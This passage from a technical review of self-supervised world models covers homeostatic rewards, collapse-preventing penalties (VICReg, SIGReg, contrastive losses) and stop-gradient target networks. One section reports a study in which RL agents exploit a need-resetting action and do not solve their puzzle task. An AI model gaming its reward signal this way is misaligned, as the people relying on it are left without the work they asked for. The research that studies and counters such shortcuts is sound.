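Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue instead that an agent that minimizes error over a long future has reason to seek information now. They concede that this account may not extend to the details of rollercoasters and poetry, and that the free-energy principle is "a framework, not a testable hypothesis in and of itself". Their answer therefore depends on particular models, which can make specific predictions and be shown wrong.

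The charge of triviality is less serious in engineering, where the designer writes the expectations instead of having to discover them, and can give the dark room a low probability. But once the distribution p is fixed, log p(s) is an ordinary reward for being in certain states. The robot leaves the room because the designer chose a p that gives the room a low reward, and a hand-written reward with the same values would produce the same behaviour.

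### Homeostatic rewards and a shortcut to satisfaction

A homeostatic reward encodes the designer's expectations as setpoints and includes needs that grow even when the agent does nothing. A parked robot's battery runs down, so its drive rises and its reward turns negative. The agent may even have to act before anything has gone wrong. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that hears a bell before each exposure to cold. It learns to shiver at the bell, which briefly raises its temperature slightly above its setpoint but reduces the total deviation.

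The agent can still escape the work if some action changes the internal variable directly. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a single-author preprint, tests what happens when such an action exists. The agent lives in a small grid world and has three needs, each between 0 and 1: to see new views, to grasp objects and to open doors. Its drive is

D(h) = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

and its reward for each step is the reduction in drive, D(h(t)) − D(h(t+1)). All three needs start at 0.5, which gives a drive of 0.75, and each grows by a fixed amount g per step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing a door lowers the corresponding need by 1, though never below zero.

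The agent receives this satiation reward in addition to a task reward for solving the puzzle. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing, but in half of the comparison that action resets all three needs to zero without a penalty.

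Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. The DoorKey runs used two rates of need growth, with and without advantage normalization. An advantage is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and normalization rescales these estimates within each small batch of data. A run counted as solved if the agent's average success rate near the end of training was at least 90%.

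| Task | Growth per step | Normalization | Solved with reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, the agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. The effect is far too large to be chance and appeared in both tasks, but both are small puzzles and the experiments used only one learning algorithm, PPO. Metoyer did not vary PPO's entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly the algorithm favours random behaviour, and names this as the most important omission.

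#### Why the best policy still solves the task

Resetting doesn't earn the agent more reward than working. As in Keramati and Gutkin's undiscounted case, gains and losses cancel, so an episode's total satiation reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Since the drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. With a discount factor γ, each intermediate drive D_t appears once with the factor +γ^t and once with −γ^(t−1), so it contributes −(1 − γ)γ^(t−1) D_t, which is zero or less. The limit also holds when the agent resets, because resetting sets the drive to zero, which is an allowed value.

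An agent that doesn't solve the task receives no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. Metoyer compared this with the return from solving the task, using 200 layouts of each puzzle. For each layout, Metoyer searched for the shortest solution and replayed it in the real environment to measure its reward. In the settings with a reset action, the best solving sequences earned at least 1.46 on every layout. These sequences included one or two resets before the puzzle was solved.

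So the objective's optimum was a useful policy, and the learner failed to find it. That differs from the worked example, where the inert policy is optimal. Metoyer ran this check after the experiments and gave the search full knowledge of each layout, whereas the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid. The check therefore doesn't establish the best policy under the agent's limited view. But when the reset action was unavailable, agents with the same view solved most runs. Adding the action only gives them another option, so limited vision is unlikely to explain the collapse.

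#### What the agents learned instead

The agents with a reset action kept moving, but their policies were close to random. Between 73% and 92% of their episodes included picking up the key, but the door was open in just 14–17% of them, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. In the four DoorKey settings, the median entropy of their action choices was between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for choosing all seven actions equally often. The median share of steps on which they pressed reset was 6% or 10% at the slower growth rate, below the 14% of a uniformly random policy, and 27% or 19% at the faster rate. When Metoyer replayed the trained policies, they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward.

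Metoyer's plausible but untested hypothesis is that a nearly random policy already keeps the needs low. Such a policy would press reset about 91 times in a full episode and collect most of the available satiation without any skill. Further learning would mostly adjust the timing of the presses. The goal reward is rare and competes with the relief that every press brings. The training logs fit this account. Half of the DoorKey runs had reached the goal by step 27,344, so the agents usually encountered the task reward early. Yet of the 77 runs that found the goal and ended in failure, only seven had partly learned to reach it before declining.

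A resettable reward was also worse than no satiation reward at all. In DoorKey with normalization on, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs, but those that also had the resettable signal at the slower growth rate solved 1 of 20. Agents with the same signal but no reset action solved all 20. With normalization off, agents with only the task reward solved none of their 20 runs, so the comparison can't show whether the resettable signal hurt performance in that setting.

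Even without a reset action, agents with fast-growing needs could get stuck repeating the same actions. At a growth rate of 1/40 with normalization on, all nine failed DoorKey runs ended with the agent repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, relieving its need to grasp each time. At 1/30, this happened in 18 of 20 runs. The strategy was poor even for earning reward. At 1/20, agents that used it had a satiation return between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. The behavior did not persist in KeyCorridor at any growth rate, nor in DoorKey with normalization off, so it seems to depend heavily on the task and the training settings.

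#### Charging for the reset

A price on the reset action restored the task. Metoyer subtracted a fixed cost for every press in DoorKey, at the slower growth rate with normalization on:

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

At 0.1, every run succeeded, though learning was slower than without a reset action. This contradicted Metoyer's own registered prediction that the agents would keep pressing and solve only about 3 of 20 runs.

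A rough calculation suggests why the change falls between 0.01 and 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a random policy's presses over a full episode are equivalent to about 14 undiscounted presses. At a penalty of 0.01 per press, they total 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.75. At 0.1 they total 1.4, so pressing at random loses more than satiation can ever return. If this is the right explanation, the penalty has to make pressing unprofitable for an untrained agent, which takes a higher penalty than making it unprofitable for an optimal one. On a simplified grid, Metoyer found that the optimal policy stops pressing at a penalty of only 0.0114. No run tested a penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the experiment can't separate the two conditions.

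## Constraints on the spread of the representation

Metoyer's penalty on the reset action discourages trivial solutions in the policy, but the encoder needs its own constraint. The oldest kind rules out a constant representation by requiring the representation to be spread out over some set of observations. It doesn't specify what the representation should encode, so the stability objective still determines that.

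### Slow feature analysis

The 2002 algorithm of Wiskott and Sejnowski minimizes the slowness loss under three constraints:

- Zero mean requires each output to average to zero. On its own this excludes nothing of interest, because the slowness loss ignores a constant offset. But the mean square of an output equals its variance only if the mean is zero. Otherwise an output stuck at 1 would have a mean square of 1 and pass the next constraint.
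- Unit variance excludes the constant output. It also prevents training from lowering the loss by shrinking everything, as Yao and colleagues saw with a linear encoder.
- Decorrelation excludes copies. Without it, all 64 outputs could be the single slowest feature.

In the worked example with background b, position p and noise n, unit variance means

w_b² + w_p² + w_n² = 1

The slowness loss is still 0.2 w_p² + 2 w_n², so the best encoder has w_b = 1 (or −1) and a loss of zero. Its output has full variance but contains only the background. The constraint rules out complete collapse but makes slow-feature collapse the optimum.

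A second output would encode the position. It has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it can't contain any background, and the position is the slowest feature left, with a loss of 0.2. The constraints fix how many features the encoder keeps, and the objective selects the slowest ones first. This works if few features are slower than the one that matters. But suppose every number in the robot's camera image had its own small brightness offset, which changed only between episodes. These offsets would be 12,288 independent features with a slowness loss of zero, and they would fill all 64 outputs, leaving none for the position.

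Self-prediction is less biased towards the background, because encoding the position also gives zero loss when the predictor knows the action. An encoder that mixes background and position has an error of 0.01 w_b² w_p², so training moves towards whichever has more weight at the start. Any unpredictable motion gives the background the lower loss. If the wheels slip by 10%, as in the earlier example, encoding the position gives a loss of about 0.002, while encoding the background still gives zero.

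### Contrastive losses

A contrastive loss replaces the explicit constraint with a matching task. For each predicted representation ẑ, the batch contains one positive z⁺, the representation of the image that the camera actually took, and several negatives z⁻, the representations of other images. With s as a measure of similarity, the most common version, InfoNCE, is

loss = −log [ exp s(ẑ, z⁺) / ( exp s(ẑ, z⁺) + Σ exp s(ẑ, z⁻) ) ]

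The fraction is the probability of picking the right match by similarity. If the encoder is constant, all similarities are equal, so with 127 negatives the fraction is 1/128 and the loss is log 128, or about 4.85, which is no better than guessing. The loss can only fall below this level if different images get different representations.

The choice of negatives determines which differences the objective rewards. In the standard setup, negatives come from the same time step in other episodes. Anything that stays fixed within an episode and differs between episodes then separates the positive from every negative, which is why *Contrast encodes inductive bias* attributes the slow-feature failure to the objective rather than any particular architecture. One of its tests used real video of a swinging pendulum and a two-dimensional representation. Without added noise, the representations formed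 a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. With a fixed noise pattern in each episode, the ring broke into clusters, one per episode. Each episode still traced an arc in the direction of the motion, but the arcs of different episodes didn't line up, so a probe couldn't read the angle.

### Variance and covariance penalties

VICReg, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, turns two of the constraints from slow feature analysis into penalties and needs no negatives. For a batch of D-dimensional representations, with z_j as the j-th component, the penalties are

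variance loss = mean over j of max(0, 1 − √(Var(z_j) + ε))

covariance loss = (1/D) Σ Cov(z_i, z_j)², summed over all i ≠ j

The small constant ε keeps the gradient of the square root finite. The variance loss is about 1 for a constant component and zero once the standard deviation reaches 1, so larger spreads cost nothing. The covariance loss penalizes components that carry the same information. If all 64 components were copies of one unit-variance feature, the variance loss would be zero and the covariance loss 63. (Some papers print the covariance loss without the square, but then negative covariances could cancel positive ones.)

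Both penalties depend only on variances and covariances, so some unwanted solutions can satisfy them. Suppose z₁ is a standard normal variable and z₂ equals z₁ or −z₁ with equal probability, independently of z₁. The two components are uncorrelated and each has unit variance, yet all the points lie on two crossing lines. The clock-like state that does not depend on the camera input also satisfies both penalties if its radius is √2 and episodes start at random angles.

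### Random projections: SIGReg

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, propose a penalty on the whole shape of the distribution. Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg) pushes the representations towards a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. Testing this directly in 64 dimensions would be expensive, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional shadows of the data:

1. Take the representations of a batch, z₁ to z_N.
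2. Draw M random directions of length 1.
3. Project every representation onto each direction, which gives M lists of N numbers.
4. Compare each list h₁ to h_N with a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley statistic.
5. Average the M results, and draw new directions at the next training step.

The Epps–Pulley statistic uses the characteristic function, which at frequency t is the average of exp(i t h) over the list:

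φ(t) = (1/N) Σ exp(i t h_n)

The characteristic function of a standard normal distribution is exp(−t²/2), which is 0.61 at t = 1. For a batch that has collapsed to zero, it is 1 at every t. The Epps–Pulley statistic adds up the squared gap between the two curves over t, with a weight that fades at high frequencies. Balestriero and LeCun chose it over tests based on higher moments, such as skewness, because a finite number of moments doesn't determine a distribution, and the gradients become unstable as more moments are added. The gradient of the Epps–Pulley statistic is bounded for any data. If the test instead checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection, SIGReg turns into VICReg as the number of directions grows.

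The table below compares the penalties for several representations with two components. It assumes unlimited data and bell-shaped distributions for b and p, and it omits the statistic's batch-size factor. The symbol b′ denotes a second background feature, such as lighting.

| Representation | VICReg variance | VICReg covariance | SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| (b, b) | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
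| (b, ±b), random sign | 0 | 0 | 0.018 |
| (b, b′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b, p) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SIGReg detects the crossing lines that VICReg misses, though the penalty is small. Neither method distinguishes the last two rows, where one representation contains the robot's position and the other doesn't. SIGReg can also fail to penalize a recurrent state that doesn't depend on the camera. If the state starts each episode as a random draw from the target distribution and then only rotates, its distribution never changes, and both the penalty and the self-prediction loss are zero.

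### What LeJEPA proves

Balestriero and LeCun justify the Gaussian target by its effect on probes fitted after training, for tasks the designer didn't know about. For linear probes, they compare two sets of representations with the same information and total variance, only one of which has equal variance in all directions. The other set gives less reliable probe weights and, if the probe uses regularization, more biased weights on at least one task. For probes that average over nearby examples, they prove under smoothness conditions that the Gaussian with equal variance in all directions uniquely minimizes the leading term of the squared bias (for kernel probes, an upper bound on that term).

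These results compare representations that contain the same information and differ only in its geometry. They can justify preferring one arrangement of the features over another, but they do not help decide which features to encode.

SIGReg is guaranteed to prevent collapse because it goes to zero exactly when the distribution approaches the target, but this guarantee requires matching in every direction and unlimited data. For M directions in K dimensions, the bound on the remaining mismatch shrinks as M^(−2α/(K−1)), where α measures how smooth the distribution is. With 1,024 directions and 192 dimensions, that factor is still 0.93 for α = 1, so the bound is only useful for very smooth distributions. Drawing new directions at every step seems to matter more in practice. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than a fixed set of thousands.

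LeJEPA trains on photographs. Its prediction loss trains the encoder to give different crops of one image similar representations. A linear classifier on the frozen encoder reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, without the extra networks that earlier methods needed to avoid collapse. The training loss also tracked accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 85%. These results may not carry over to video, because two frames share mostly the background, while two crops of a photograph often share its subject, which is what a classifier needs.

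Researchers disagree about whether training reaches the isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, report that SIGReg can't achieve its target in practice and that LeJEPA's features aren't equally spread in all directions. They also argue that the target conflicts with the loss that aligns the crops, because that loss ties a representation's length to its direction, while the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Their alternative constrains length and direction separately and matched LeJEPA's accuracy on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes over the data. These findings undermine the claim that the isotropic Gaussian is the right target, but they aren't evidence that SIGReg fails to prevent collapse.

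### Planning with LeWorldModel

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, apply SIGReg to the robot's problem. Their model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions, with no rewards. Its loss has two terms:

loss = self-prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

The encoder represents each image as 192 numbers. To plan, the system encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then samples 300 action sequences and uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It keeps the 30 sequences whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal's representation, samples new ones around them, and repeats. Because the search ranks plans by the distance between representations, a collapsed encoder would make every plan look equally good.

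In Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block into a target pose. LeWM succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92%, and PLDM in 78%. PLDM is an earlier JEPA world model with a seven-term loss derived from VICReg. DINO-WM avoids collapse by freezing an image encoder pretrained on about 124 million photographs. LeWM also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than both other models at moving a two-joint arm and slightly worse than DINO-WM at moving a cube in three dimensions.

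SIGReg accounts for only part of the Push-T gap. LeWM's success rate also fell to 78% when Maes and colleagues trained its predictor without dropout, a routine technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Success stayed above 80% when the regularizer's weight, λ, was between 0.01 and 0.2, but dropped sharply at 0.5, where the regularizer overwhelmed the prediction loss.

Relative to its rivals, LeWM did worst on the simplest task, which was to steer a dot through a door between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that representations of a world with so few degrees of freedom can't easily match a 192-dimensional Gaussian. Yet a linear probe recovered the dot's position from LeWM's representation as accurately as from PLDM's, with a correlation of 0.996 for both. If the Gaussian target caused the poor result, it did so by distorting the distances the planner relies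 on, not by removing information about the dot's position.

Boylan and Hokamp (2026), in *No Gaussian Required*, retrained LeWM as a baseline for a rival method. On the two-room task, success was 85.5% with SIGReg and 28.0% without any term to prevent collapse, where the prediction loss fell to nearly zero. This is the clearest evidence here that a spread constraint prevents collapse. On a harder task, where an arm operates a drawer, a window, buttons and a cube, success with SIGReg was only 58%. Random actions scored 52% in a single run of 50 episodes, which is too few to distinguish the two. The representation hadn't collapsed, and a model trained to identify the agent's actions instead of using SIGReg reached 80%.

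### The bias towards slow features

The worked example predicts that a representation can satisfy every spread constraint and still contain only background. In 2022, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* showed this for VICReg with an explicit solution to the paper's moving-dot task. The encoder copies D values of the fixed noise and the predictor returns its input unchanged, so the prediction loss is zero. The covariance loss is also zero because the noise values are independent, and the variance loss is zero if the noise is strong enough. InfoNCE has the same weakness because, with unlimited negatives, its optimum requires only that matching pairs coincide and that the representations cover a sphere evenly, and suitably scaled noise meets both conditions.

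The paper's probe results, described earlier, are consistent with this solution. Networks trained directly on the dot's position could still find it, so the noise hadn't hidden it. Replacing the noise with a single stationary dot caused a similar drop, so the failure doesn't depend on having thousands of random background values. Models trained to reconstruct the image kept information about the dot unless the noise was very bright.

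Later work mostly confirms the result but shows that it is a matter of degree. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, the probe error rose gradually with the strength of the fixed noise until the probe did little better than guessing, and more or longer episodes didn't help. Maes and colleagues fitted a decoder to LeWM's representation during training and found that images decoded early on showed only slow features, while later ones recovered the whole scene. The bias may therefore mainly affect the order of learning when there is no distractor that can fill the representation. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that LeWM lost the ball in Pong with its default settings, although tuning the weight of SIGReg recovered much of the ball's position.

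*AVL-JEPA* (Qiao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a general reason why a better-shaped distribution can't remove the bias. VICReg and SIGReg are computed from the representations in a batch, without the actions that led to them. How a representation changes with the action is a conditional property, and it differs among many encoders that have the same overall distribution. In the worked example, z = b and z = p have identical distributions, but only one of them changes with the robot's actions.

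### Measuring spread within an episode

A designer can keep spread constraints but weaken the bias by changing which observations they apply to. LeWM computes SIGReg separately at each time step, across the episodes in a batch, so differences between episodes count fully towards the required spread. In the worked example, suppose the variance must instead be 1 within each long episode. The background is constant within an episode, so the constraint becomes w_p² + w_n² = 1. The best encoder then has w_p = 1, with a slowness loss of 0.2. The weight w_b affects neither the loss nor the constraint, so some background may remain until weight decay removes it.

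The contrastive version takes its negatives from other moments of the same episode. The positive and every negative then share the same noise pattern, so encoding it no longer helps to find the match. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* reports that this change alone lowered probe errors under fixed noise to about the level of supervised networks, for both the moving dot and the pendulum, and that the pendulum's ring reappeared.

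This remedy requires an episode to cover a good part of the possible states, since a robot that barely moves provides negatives that look just like the positive. Noise that drifts over roughly the length of an episode is also a problem, because it differs between early and late frames and the model can again use it to tell them apart. The largest remaining errors occurred with this kind of noise.

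A constraint within episodes also has a drawback, because it does not train the encoder to retain information that stays constant throughout an episode, such as which of several rooms the robot is in, even if a later task depends on it. PLDM's loss addresses this by including variance terms both across episodes and over time, but this means more weights to tune. Maes and colleagues had to set six for PLDM and one for LeWM.

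SIGReg does not constrain the order of representations in time, which may have a benefit. During training on Push-T, LeWM's representations followed increasingly straight paths, although nothing in the loss rewards straightness. Maes and colleagues suspect that the missing constraint causes this. They call the straightening a form of temporal collapse, but it appears to help planning.

### SIGReg as variational free energy

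Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, connect these penalties to Friston's free-energy principle. Free energy, the upper bound on surprise from the dark-room debate, is the difference between two terms:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity measures how far the agent's estimate of the current state differs from its model's prediction. If the estimate and prediction are both bell curves with fixed, equal spread in every direction, minimizing complexity is the same as minimizing the squared prediction error, which is the self-prediction loss. Accuracy measures how well the state explains the image. A JEPA has no decoder to compute accuracy, so Arnez and Gomez-Villa substitute the mutual information between image and representation, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other.

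For a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs, the mutual information between the input and the representation is infinite. The standard remedy is to assume a small, constant amount of noise on the representation. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the representation minus a constant, so a penalty that keeps the entropy high can be used in place of accuracy.

On this reading, VICReg is a poor substitute because it estimates the entropy from above:

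true entropy ≤ entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariances ≤ VICReg's estimate

Raising an upper bound on entropy doesn't guarantee that the true entropy rises. For the two crossing lines, VICReg's estimate is 2.84, the entropy of a full two-dimensional Gaussian, while the true entropy without the imagined noise is minus infinity. If the representation is an isotropic Gaussian, all three quantities are equal. Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that in this case the loss is a valid free energy that still bounds surprise.

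This adds a criterion for choosing between spread penalties, namely whether they bound the entropy from above or below. It also shows that current JEPA planners lack a term that rewards actions for the range of future states they would reveal. A proof assistant has checked the algebra, but the paper reports no experiments. Its central theorem also assumes that SIGReg makes the representation Gaussian, and Das and Chaudhari deny that it does.

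The free-energy interpretation also does not correct the bias towards slow features. In the worked example, z = b and z = p both have an entropy of 1.42, and both are perfectly predictable when the action is known. They therefore have the same free energy, although one encodes the robot's position and the other encodes the colour of the wall.

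## Stop-gradients and slow target networks

A spread constraint makes a constant encoder score badly. With stop-gradients and target networks, a constant encoder still scores perfectly, but the training updates change so that the encoder usually doesn't become constant.

### The update rules

The full gradient of the self-prediction loss also trains the encoder to make the target easier to predict. A stop-gradient drops this effect. Training computes the target with the current encoder, whose weights are φ, and then treats it as a fixed number, as if it had come from the camera:

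φ ← φ − η ∇ ‖P(f_φ(o(t)), a(t)) − sg[f_φ(o(t+1))]‖²

Here η is the learning rate, and sg marks the part held constant when computing the gradient. The target still changes between steps, because each step recomputes it with the updated weights.

A target network is a second copy of the encoder, with weights φ̄, that produces the targets and slowly follows the first:

φ̄ ← τ φ̄ + (1 − τ) φ

With τ = 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the current encoder at each step, so it is roughly an average of the encoder's last hundred versions. Many papers call this copy an exponential moving average, or EMA. Setting τ = 0 gives the plain stop-gradient, which some papers call a detached target.

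BYOL and SimSiam popularized these rules for photographs. Both train an encoder to produce matching representations of two distorted versions of the same photograph, with a small predictor network on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. BYOL takes its targets from a copy of the encoder whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's past weights, while SimSiam uses the current encoder. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, hides parts of a clip and predicts the representations that an averaged encoder gives them.

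### One weight and one predictor

The position signal p from the three-signal example is enough to show the mechanism. It has variance 1, and successive values have a correlation of 0.9. Let the encoder be z = w p, and let the predictor multiply z by a number P without seeing the action. The average loss is then

loss = w² (P² − 1.8 P + 1)

The best predictor is P = 0.9 for any w, which leaves an error of 0.19 w² from the random actions. The two gradients with respect to w are

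full gradient = 2w (P² − 1.8 P + 1)

stop-gradient = 2Pw (P − 0.9)

Training subtracts the gradient, so a positive value shrinks w and a negative value makes it grow.

| Predictor | Full gradient | With stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0.8 | 0.40 w | −0.16 w |
| P = 0.9 | 0.38 w | 0 |
| P = 1 | 0.40 w | 0.20 w |

Under the full gradient, w shrinks even with the best predictor, because a smaller w makes the unpredictable part of the motion smaller. With the stop-gradient, the encoder can lower the loss only by improving the prediction. At P = 0.9, rescaling the input would not improve the prediction, so w does not change.

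With a plain slowness loss, P is fixed at 1 and w still shrinks. At a step size of 0.1, w shrinks by 2% per step with a stop-gradient, compared with 4% under the full gradient. A target network with τ = 0.99 reduces this to about 0.1% per step, so w takes about 700 steps to halve instead of 34. Adding a slow target network to a slowness loss therefore only delays the collapse, and a short test run may end before it happens. These methods can prevent collapse only if the predictor can learn a value of P below 1.

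The predictor also has to learn fast enough. Its gradient is 2w²(P − 0.9), which is small when w is small. If the predictor's learning rate is κ times the encoder's and the steps are small, w² − P²/κ stays constant during training. If P starts at 1 and w at 0.3, then with κ = 1, w falls to zero and P stops at 0.95. With κ = 10, P reaches 0.9 and w settles at 0.27. From this start, w avoids collapsing to zero only if κ is above about 2.1.

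### A theorem for linear encoders

Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this result for reinforcement learning. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent follows a fixed policy. The encoder is a table Φ in which each state's row is its representation, a list of k numbers. The predictor is a k-by-k matrix P. They assume P is the best possible predictor for Φ at every moment, and that Φ follows the stop-gradient update in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, ΦᵀΦ never changes.

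The proof uses the fact that the prediction depends on Φ and P only through their product, A = ΦP. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A, with the target held fixed.

1. Because P is optimal, changing it slightly can't lower the loss, so ΦᵀG = 0.
2. The stop-gradient update moves Φ in the direction −GPᵀ.
3. Multiplying this direction by Φᵀ gives −ΦᵀGPᵀ, which is zero by step 1.
4. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is the sum of this product and its transpose, so it is zero as well.

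The entries of ΦᵀΦ determine the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. Training can therefore rotate the columns together, but it can't shrink them or line them up, so columns that start out different can't become identical.

The theorem still allows a column that assigns the same number to every state, because ΦᵀΦ doesn't subtract the mean of each column. Since the columns remain independent, at most one dimension can be lost this way. This hardly matters for a 64-number representation, but a one-number representation could collapse completely without violating the theorem.

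In simulations by Tang and colleagues, using the full gradient caused collapse, with the two components lining up. Keeping the stop-gradient but adding zero-mean random noise to the optimal predictor had the same effect, and more noise made it worse. The one-weight example suggests why errors that average to zero still do harm. If P is 0.9 plus zero-mean noise of variance σ², the average gradient with the stop-gradient in place is 2σ²w, which is positive, so w shrinks.

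Larger learning rates also weakened the protection. Each update is at right angles to the existing columns, and a finite step in that direction slightly changes the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Tang and colleagues compared learning rates from 0.01 to 10, using fewer steps at the higher rates to keep total movement comparable, and found that alignment between the components increased with the learning rate. They describe the result as partial collapse, although the representations still contained information about the transitions.

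### Which features survive

The theorem establishes how much of the representation's spread survives, but not what the representation encodes. Tang and colleagues also address this second question for environments where moving from state x to state y is as likely as moving from y to x. If the columns start orthogonal with length 1 and the starting states are uniformly distributed, training never decreases a measure of how much the representation captures about the transitions. The measure is highest when the columns span the k most predictable features, those with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, between successive steps.

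The sign of the correlation doesn't matter because the predictor can learn it. A light that switches on and off at alternate steps has a correlation of −1 and is perfectly predictable. This measure ranks it equal to a feature that never changes, while slow feature analysis would rank it last.

Training doesn't always reach the maximum. The encoder receives its gradient through the predictor, so learning stops if the best available predictor is zero. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states in which the agent switches state 90% of the time. A one-number representation that starts near the less predictable feature moves to a mixture for which the best prediction is always zero, and stays there. The measure can also fall when transitions have a preferred direction. For such environments, Tang and colleagues propose training a second representation that predicts backwards in time.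 On 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, this performed about as well overall as forward prediction alone.

In the three-signal example, the preference for predictable features becomes the familiar preference for the background. With z = w_b b + w_p p + w_n n, the stop-gradient for each weight is

2P w_i (P − ρ_i)

where ρ_i is the correlation of that signal with its next value: 1 for the background, 0.9 for the position and 0 for the noise. The best P is the average of these correlations, weighted by the squared weights. Signals more predictable than this average grow, while the others shrink, and the sum of the squared weights stays constant. If all three weights start at 1, the noise disappears first. The position then loses about 2% per step relative to the background, until z contains only the background.

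Giving the predictor the action doesn't change this. The random actions in the example are uncorrelated with the current position, so including them removes part of the prediction error but leaves the encoder's gradient the same. A second output that starts orthogonal to the first would keep the position, much as in slow feature analysis. Stop-gradients therefore don't solve the problem of many slow distractors.

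### Current, detached and averaged targets

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to predictors that take the action as input, encoders that read a fixed number of recent observations, and averaged targets. The extended theorem still assumes linear networks, an optimal predictor and infinitely small steps, and covers self-prediction without a reward loss. As in the earlier proof, the guarantee doesn't require averaging.

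They also show that the stop-gradient corrects a bias in random environments. Even when an encoder already allows the best possible prediction of the average next representation, the full gradient can keep changing the encoder to reduce the remaining randomness. This effect is the 0.38 w in the table above. With a stop-gradient, training can settle at such an encoder.

Their experiments compared online targets, which use the current encoder with its full gradient, with detached and averaged targets. In two small control problems, with 100 random seeds each, they trained linear encoders that output two numbers and whose two components were initially orthogonal. The alignment between the components stayed several orders of magnitude lower with detached or averaged targets than with online ones.

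They then trained neural networks on four tasks with simulated bodies, adding self-prediction to an ordinary reward-based loss. The encoders had 50 outputs, and the representation started at full rank, with 50 independent dimensions. With online targets and a squared error, the rank fell sharply, most of all in the tasks with the largest observations, and the agents earned less reward. With detached or averaged targets, the rank fell less and the agents earned more. The reward-based loss was evidently not enough to preserve the rank when the self-prediction loss could still change the targets.

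In 20 small grid-world puzzles with partial views and rare rewards, only the averaged target preserved the rank. Rank fell during training with the detached target, with the online target, and in an agent without self-prediction. The theorem doesn't predict a difference between detached and averaged targets, so the linear analysis leaves out something about recurrent networks or training with rewards. Ni and colleagues recommend starting with an averaged target, but their experiments didn't include learning from images.

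By contrast, the earlier *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020) found that performance on ten Atari games peaked with no averaging when training used randomly distorted images. Its explanation is that the distortions already stabilize training, while a slow target delays learning when the agent has little experience to learn from. Averaging therefore seems to need tuning for each task.

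### How a stop-gradient allows separate classes

Yao and colleagues study the same remedy in a minimal model where a few ambiguous samples eventually pull all classes together. They add a linear map W, and the loss compares each sample with its label twice, once with W applied to the sample and once with W applied to the label. In each comparison, a stop-gradient holds the untransformed side fixed.

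Let r again be the fraction of ambiguous samples and v̄ the average label. With the map and the stop-gradient, each label v_i at rest satisfies

W² v_i = (1 − r) v_i + r v̄

Averaging over the labels gives W² v̄ = v̄, and subtracting this leaves

W² (v_i − v̄) = (1 − r)(v_i − v̄)

The labels can now differ in any direction where W² equals 1 − r, so W is about 0.975 with 5% ambiguous samples. As in the one-weight example, the map predicts slightly less than a full copy, which compensates for the error that would otherwise pull the labels together.

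The map isn't enough without the stop-gradient. In one dimension, labels could then stay apart only if

(1 − r) · (2W / (W² + 1))² = 1

But 2W is never larger than W² + 1, so the left side is at most 1 − r and the condition fails for every r above zero. The labels must therefore coincide, no matter how W adapts.

Yao and colleagues found the same in simulations of the minimal model. Without the stop-gradient, the distances between labels fell towards zero in every setting they tried. With it, the smallest distance typically levelled off above zero, although labels still came together along some directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits for 200 epochs, the stop-gradient kept accuracy high and preserved the distances between labels. The stop-gradient also removed the slow shrinking that they had observed in linear encoders even when no samples were ambiguous.

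However, the collapsed state is still an equilibrium of training. Yao and colleagues warn that random variation between training batches can occasionally push a run into collapse, especially if the run is very long. They extend the explanation to errors from ambiguous data, but their analysis concerns classification and gives no estimate of how likely a video model is to collapse.

### Protection that depends on training details

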